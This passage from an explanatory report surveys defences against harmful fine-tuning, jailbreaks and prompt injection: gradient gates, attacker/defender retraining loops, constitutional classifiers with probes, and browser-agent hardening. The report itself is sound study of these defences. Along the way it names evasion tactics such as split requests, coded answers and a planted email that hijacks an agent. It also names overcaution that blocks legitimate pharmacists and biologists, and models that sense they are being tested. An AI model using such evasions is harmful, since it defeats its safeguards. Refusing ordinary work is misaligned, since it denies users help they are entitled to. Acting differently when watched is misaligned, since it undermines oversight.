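where τ is a threshold that the developer sets before release. For example, if the known harmful vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), only the third direction is free. A harmless example at (1, 0, 2) has a ratio of 0.89 and passes a threshold of 0.1. A new harmful example at (1, 1, 0.1) has a ratio of 0.07, so the gate blocks it even though it wasn't in the original set. A harmless example at (3, 1, 0.2) has a ratio of 0.06, so the gate blocks that too.

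Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on three sets of harmful data. Without a defence, fine-tuning on one set raised Llama's attack success rate from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the rate did not change from its value at release in any of the six combinations of model and dataset.

The unchanged success rate confirms that the gate works on data the developer has already seen, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses different data. For two of the datasets, Huang and colleagues built the gate from the same 100 examples that they later used in the attack. For the third, they used additional harmful examples to set the threshold so that it blocked all of them. They then trained only the model's last five layers, which lie below the gate and so received no signal from the blocked examples. They warn that the protection can gradually break down once some harmful examples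 get through.

They also assume the attacker can't remove or bypass the gate. They propose merging the gate with nearby parts of the network to make this difficult, but present the method as a mechanism rather than a finished product. This assumption may be the weakest part of the defence when the weights are fully open.

The gate blocks more harmless learning when the harmless data closely resemble the harmful data. On two of the three datasets, it let every harmless example through. On BeaverTails, the hardest, it let through 79% for Qwen3 and 69% for Llama, so the layers below the gate could learn nothing from the remaining 21% and 31%.

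When Huang and colleagues continued training on general instructions, the gate let through at least 95% of harmless examples in five of the six cases and more than 75% in the other. They got these figures by adjusting the threshold so that the gate still blocked 95% of the harmful examples, but a released model would have a fixed threshold. The gate also becomes less selective as the developer adds harmful examples to cover more kinds of attack, because harmful and harmless vectors begin to overlap.

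These pass rates measure the share of examples the model can train on, not how well it learns the task. A contract dataset might lose almost nothing, while a pharmacy dataset could lose most of its questions about overdoses. The pharmacist might not notice until the finished model answered those questions poorly and everything else well.

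## Updating defences as new attacks appear

A developer who runs a model as an online service can keep improving its defences, either by retraining the model on new attacks or by updating separate classifiers that check requests and answers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, however, it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. In the main published experiment, retraining worked very well against the attacker that supplied the training examples and less reliably against a different attack. It also lowered some of the model's scores. Separate classifiers made broadly effective jailbreaks rare in Anthropic's tests while blocking about one request in 2,000, but people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden topics probably have their requests blocked much more often.

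### Training an attacker and a defender in turn

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, alternate between training two language models, a Meta-Attacker that writes jailbreaks and a Defender that learns to refuse them. The Defender starts as a model hardened with circuit breakers, so the Meta-Attacker faces a fairly strong defence from the beginning.

The researchers had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks to give the attacker initial ideas. The attacker applies these strategies to a pool of 4,000 harmful requests, and two other models judge whether the Defender's answers are harmful. The researchers then show the attacker its failures, ask it to work out why they failed, and have it write new attempts. This continues until the attacker has succeeded on 95% of the requests or made five passes. They also fine-tune the attacker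 on its successes twice in each round.

Next, they freeze the attacker and train the Defender to refuse the successful jailbreaks. They mix in 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. In outline, round t + 1 is

$$A_{t+1}=F_1(A_t,M_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=F_2(M_0,B)$$

where A is the attacker, M is the Defender and B is the store of successful jailbreaks. The attacker continues from its previous version, but each new Defender starts again from M₀, the original model.

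Wang and colleagues ran two rounds. They tested each pair of models on 100 new harmful requests, with eight jailbreaks per request. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the eight jailbreaks worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Attacker's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Original | 55 |
| After round 1 | Original | 73 |
| After round 1 | After round 1 | 4 |
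| After round 2 | After round 1 | 9 |
| After round 2 | After round 2 | 7 |

The fall from 73% to 4% is large, but the same attacker had supplied the Defender's training examples, so the result shows that the Defender can resist familiar strategies on new requests. The fourth row is a better test of new strategies because the attacker had since trained against this Defender. The attacker's success rate rose only to 9%. The second round of defence lowered that to 7%, but the difference is two requests and could easily be chance.

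The low rates also depend on the attacker's ability. Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker. After a full round of training, it reached only 8% against the original Defender, compared with 73% for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the table. Had they used only the weaker attacker, they might have concluded that the original Defender needed no further training.

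The Defender did much worse against Simple Adaptive Attack, which came from outside the loop and was not among the ten papers. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against the original Defender, 96% after one round and 38% after two. These figures come from a rule-based judge. A language-model judge had rated most of the original Defender's answers as harmless, so the figures may overstate the danger. Still, by the rule-based measure, the Defender that resisted the Meta-Attacker on 96 of 100 requests had gained almost nothing against this attack until the second round.

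### Whether later rounds undo earlier ones

Retraining a model repeatedly on new attacks could make it lose its resistance to old ones. Wang and colleagues start each Defender from the original model to reduce this risk.

Tests on six known attacks showed no sign of forgetting. The original Defender was badly vulnerable to only one of these, CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks. CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.5% to zero after the first round and stayed there after the second. But the main results don't show how the second Defender handled jailbreaks from the first-round attacker, which would be a more direct test of forgetting. Two rounds are also too few to reveal a slow decline.

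If the developer starts again each time and keeps all the old jailbreaks, the training set grows and each round takes more computation. Users who have customised the model also have to repeat their work. If the law firm had fine-tuned the first Defender to draft contracts, the second Defender would not have that skill, because its training started from the original model.

### Stable averages and uneven scores

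The Defender's average over eleven usefulness tests hardly changed, at 56.2% originally and 56.3% after two rounds. Individual scores moved a good deal more:

| Test | Original (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 60.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28.7 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
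| Detecting hate speech (TOXIGEN) | 41.7 | 50.4 | 52.6 |

A developer who looked only at the average would miss a seven-point loss in mathematics. Oddly, one programming score rose by 14 points while the other fell by nearly seven, which may be partly due to how each test requires answers to be formatted. Most of the losses appeared in the first round, so these results don't suggest that each update causes a further loss of the same size.

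Over-refusal is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues included XSTest in the Defender's training data to prevent it, so XSTest can no longer measure it fairly, and their main results include no other test of over-refusal.

They had good reason to worry about it, because the attacker's successful strategies became more like ordinary questions. In the first round, about a quarter relied on fiction and role-play. In the second, that share fell below 5%, and the most common strategies were neutral technical wording and indirect or hypothetical questions. Even in the first round, one successful prompt asked how substances such as chocolate affect pets, which a worried owner might also ask. Training the Defender to refuse such prompts may stop some attackers, but it also teaches the model to refuse pet owners who ask the same question out of concern.

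### Putting the updates in a separate classifier

Anthropic's alternative is to leave the main model unchanged and update the safeguards around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The developer first writes a constitution, a set of rules describing which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Language models then use these rules to generate many training examples. For the bookshop, one rule might forbid naming the murderer and another might allow discussing the novel's setting. The examples would include many questions of both kinds, with some of the forbidden ones disguised. The developer trains the classifiers on these examples and on a large pool of harmless text.

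If customers start asking for the murderer's name in verse, the developer can generate examples in verse and retrain the classifiers. If the shop decides to protect the endings of its films too, the developer can add a rule. Changing the score at which a classifier blocks a request needs no training. Since the main model's weights don't change, it can still learn from examples in the prompt, at least on requests that the classifiers allow.

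The original system, however, required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of requests in production. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this limited its practical use.

### How the 2026 version works

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first looked for ways past the older system. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in coded language. For example, a customer might ask the bookshop's assistant to call each suspect by the name of a flower. An output classifier that sees only "It was the tulip" can't detect that the answer reveals the culprit.

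These disguises can make the model's answers worse. In a test on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. On its own, this cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers. To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a less expensive first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

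$$c_1+p\,c_2$$

In the first version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and p was about 10%, so the average compute was about 43% of c₂. The first check accounted for most of that because it ran on everything.

The final version replaces the first check with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity. The main model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Because c₁ is near zero and p is 5.5%, the average computation falls to about 5.5% of c₂, an eighth of the earlier version's.

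The probe is difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must score each token as it arrives. A harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, with the same kind of exponential weighting that WARDEN applies to difficult requests. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual word is less likely to block an answer.

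### What the attack tests show

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and drew out at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computation, relative to the old system (%) | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Production requests refused (%) |
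|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

High-risk jailbreaks were very rare for every system, even though attackers could adapt to each defence. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

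It is less certain that the final system is the most robust of the four. At the rate people found high-risk jailbreaks against the old system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through. Whether attackers find a jailbreak also depends on how much effort they make. Expert attackers outside the reward programme used automated tools and a great deal of work to find jailbreaks that worked broadly against the two classifiers in sequence.

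Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to the new system's 0.05% came from something other than the new design. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The new design's saving in computation is much clearer.

### What the classifiers still block wrongly

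A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for a typical user, but the refusals probably fall mostly on a few kinds of work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a legitimate question about toxicology, and the classifiers block 30% of those and nothing else. The overall refusal rate would be only 0.03%, but a pharmacist asking about toxicology would have almost a third of her questions refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

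The probe also makes part of the defence depend on the main model again, because it is trained on that model's internal activity. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that fine-tuning can rotate the direction associated with refusal. It could also shift the directions the probe uses, so a developer who lets customers fine-tune the model may have to retest, and perhaps retrain, the probe for each customised version.

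Anthropic now sells one model with two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Claude Mythos, which has looser ones. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user may get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

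Anthropic has since recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, released in September, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, and better classifiers can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. But Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, so the safeguards still greatly limit its use to biologists.

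Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, comparing their scores can show how much the classifiers lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about Anthropic's published results, paddo (2026) reports that cyber safeguards made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the older model that takes over after a block, so this fallback model needs strong defences too.

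### Hardening an agent that reads web pages

A browser agent is a language model that opens web pages, clicks and types for a user, which exposes it to prompt injection. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which OpenAI's automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but it followed the instructions in the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

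OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for weaknesses before outsiders exploit them. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which learns from its successes and failures. ITPro reports that when the attacker finds a new technique, OpenAI trains updated agents against it, concentrating on the attacks that still work. In December 2025, after this search uncovered a new class of attacks, the company released a retrained agent with tighter safeguards around it.

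This is close to Wang and colleagues' loop, applied to a product that people use. It probably has the same limitation, because the agent trains on what one attacker finds. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and, like David C, says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Google DeepMind has published its own account of the problem, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

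Browser agents also need to adapt to the many legitimate instructions on web pages. If a user asks the agent to enter her in a race, it has to follow the form's instruction to write the date of birth with the day first. Testers therefore need to check whether each update makes the agent worse at harmless tasks.

### What Anthropic reports about its latest models

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a document released with each model. The results below are self-reported and can't be used to rank models that faced different tests.

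Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports better resistance to prompt injection than Opus 4.8, with the largest gains in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. It also reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test. That is a very good result, but a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in 129 independent scenarios about 5% of the time.

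VentureBeat reports that persistent attackers got through more than half the time in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That older figure and Gray Swan's 2.0% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure Anthropic's progress. VentureBeat also points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, which is a reason to want outside checks.

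Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that this model also rarely refused harmless requests and matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. The card also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

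The trade-off is clearer when the models work as agents on security tasks. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused more harmless ones.

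Anthropic can partly make up for such changes with its classifiers. For Opus 5.5, it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, so the classifiers flag more harmless requests while Anthropic works on reducing false alarms. It says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

Pre-release tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.
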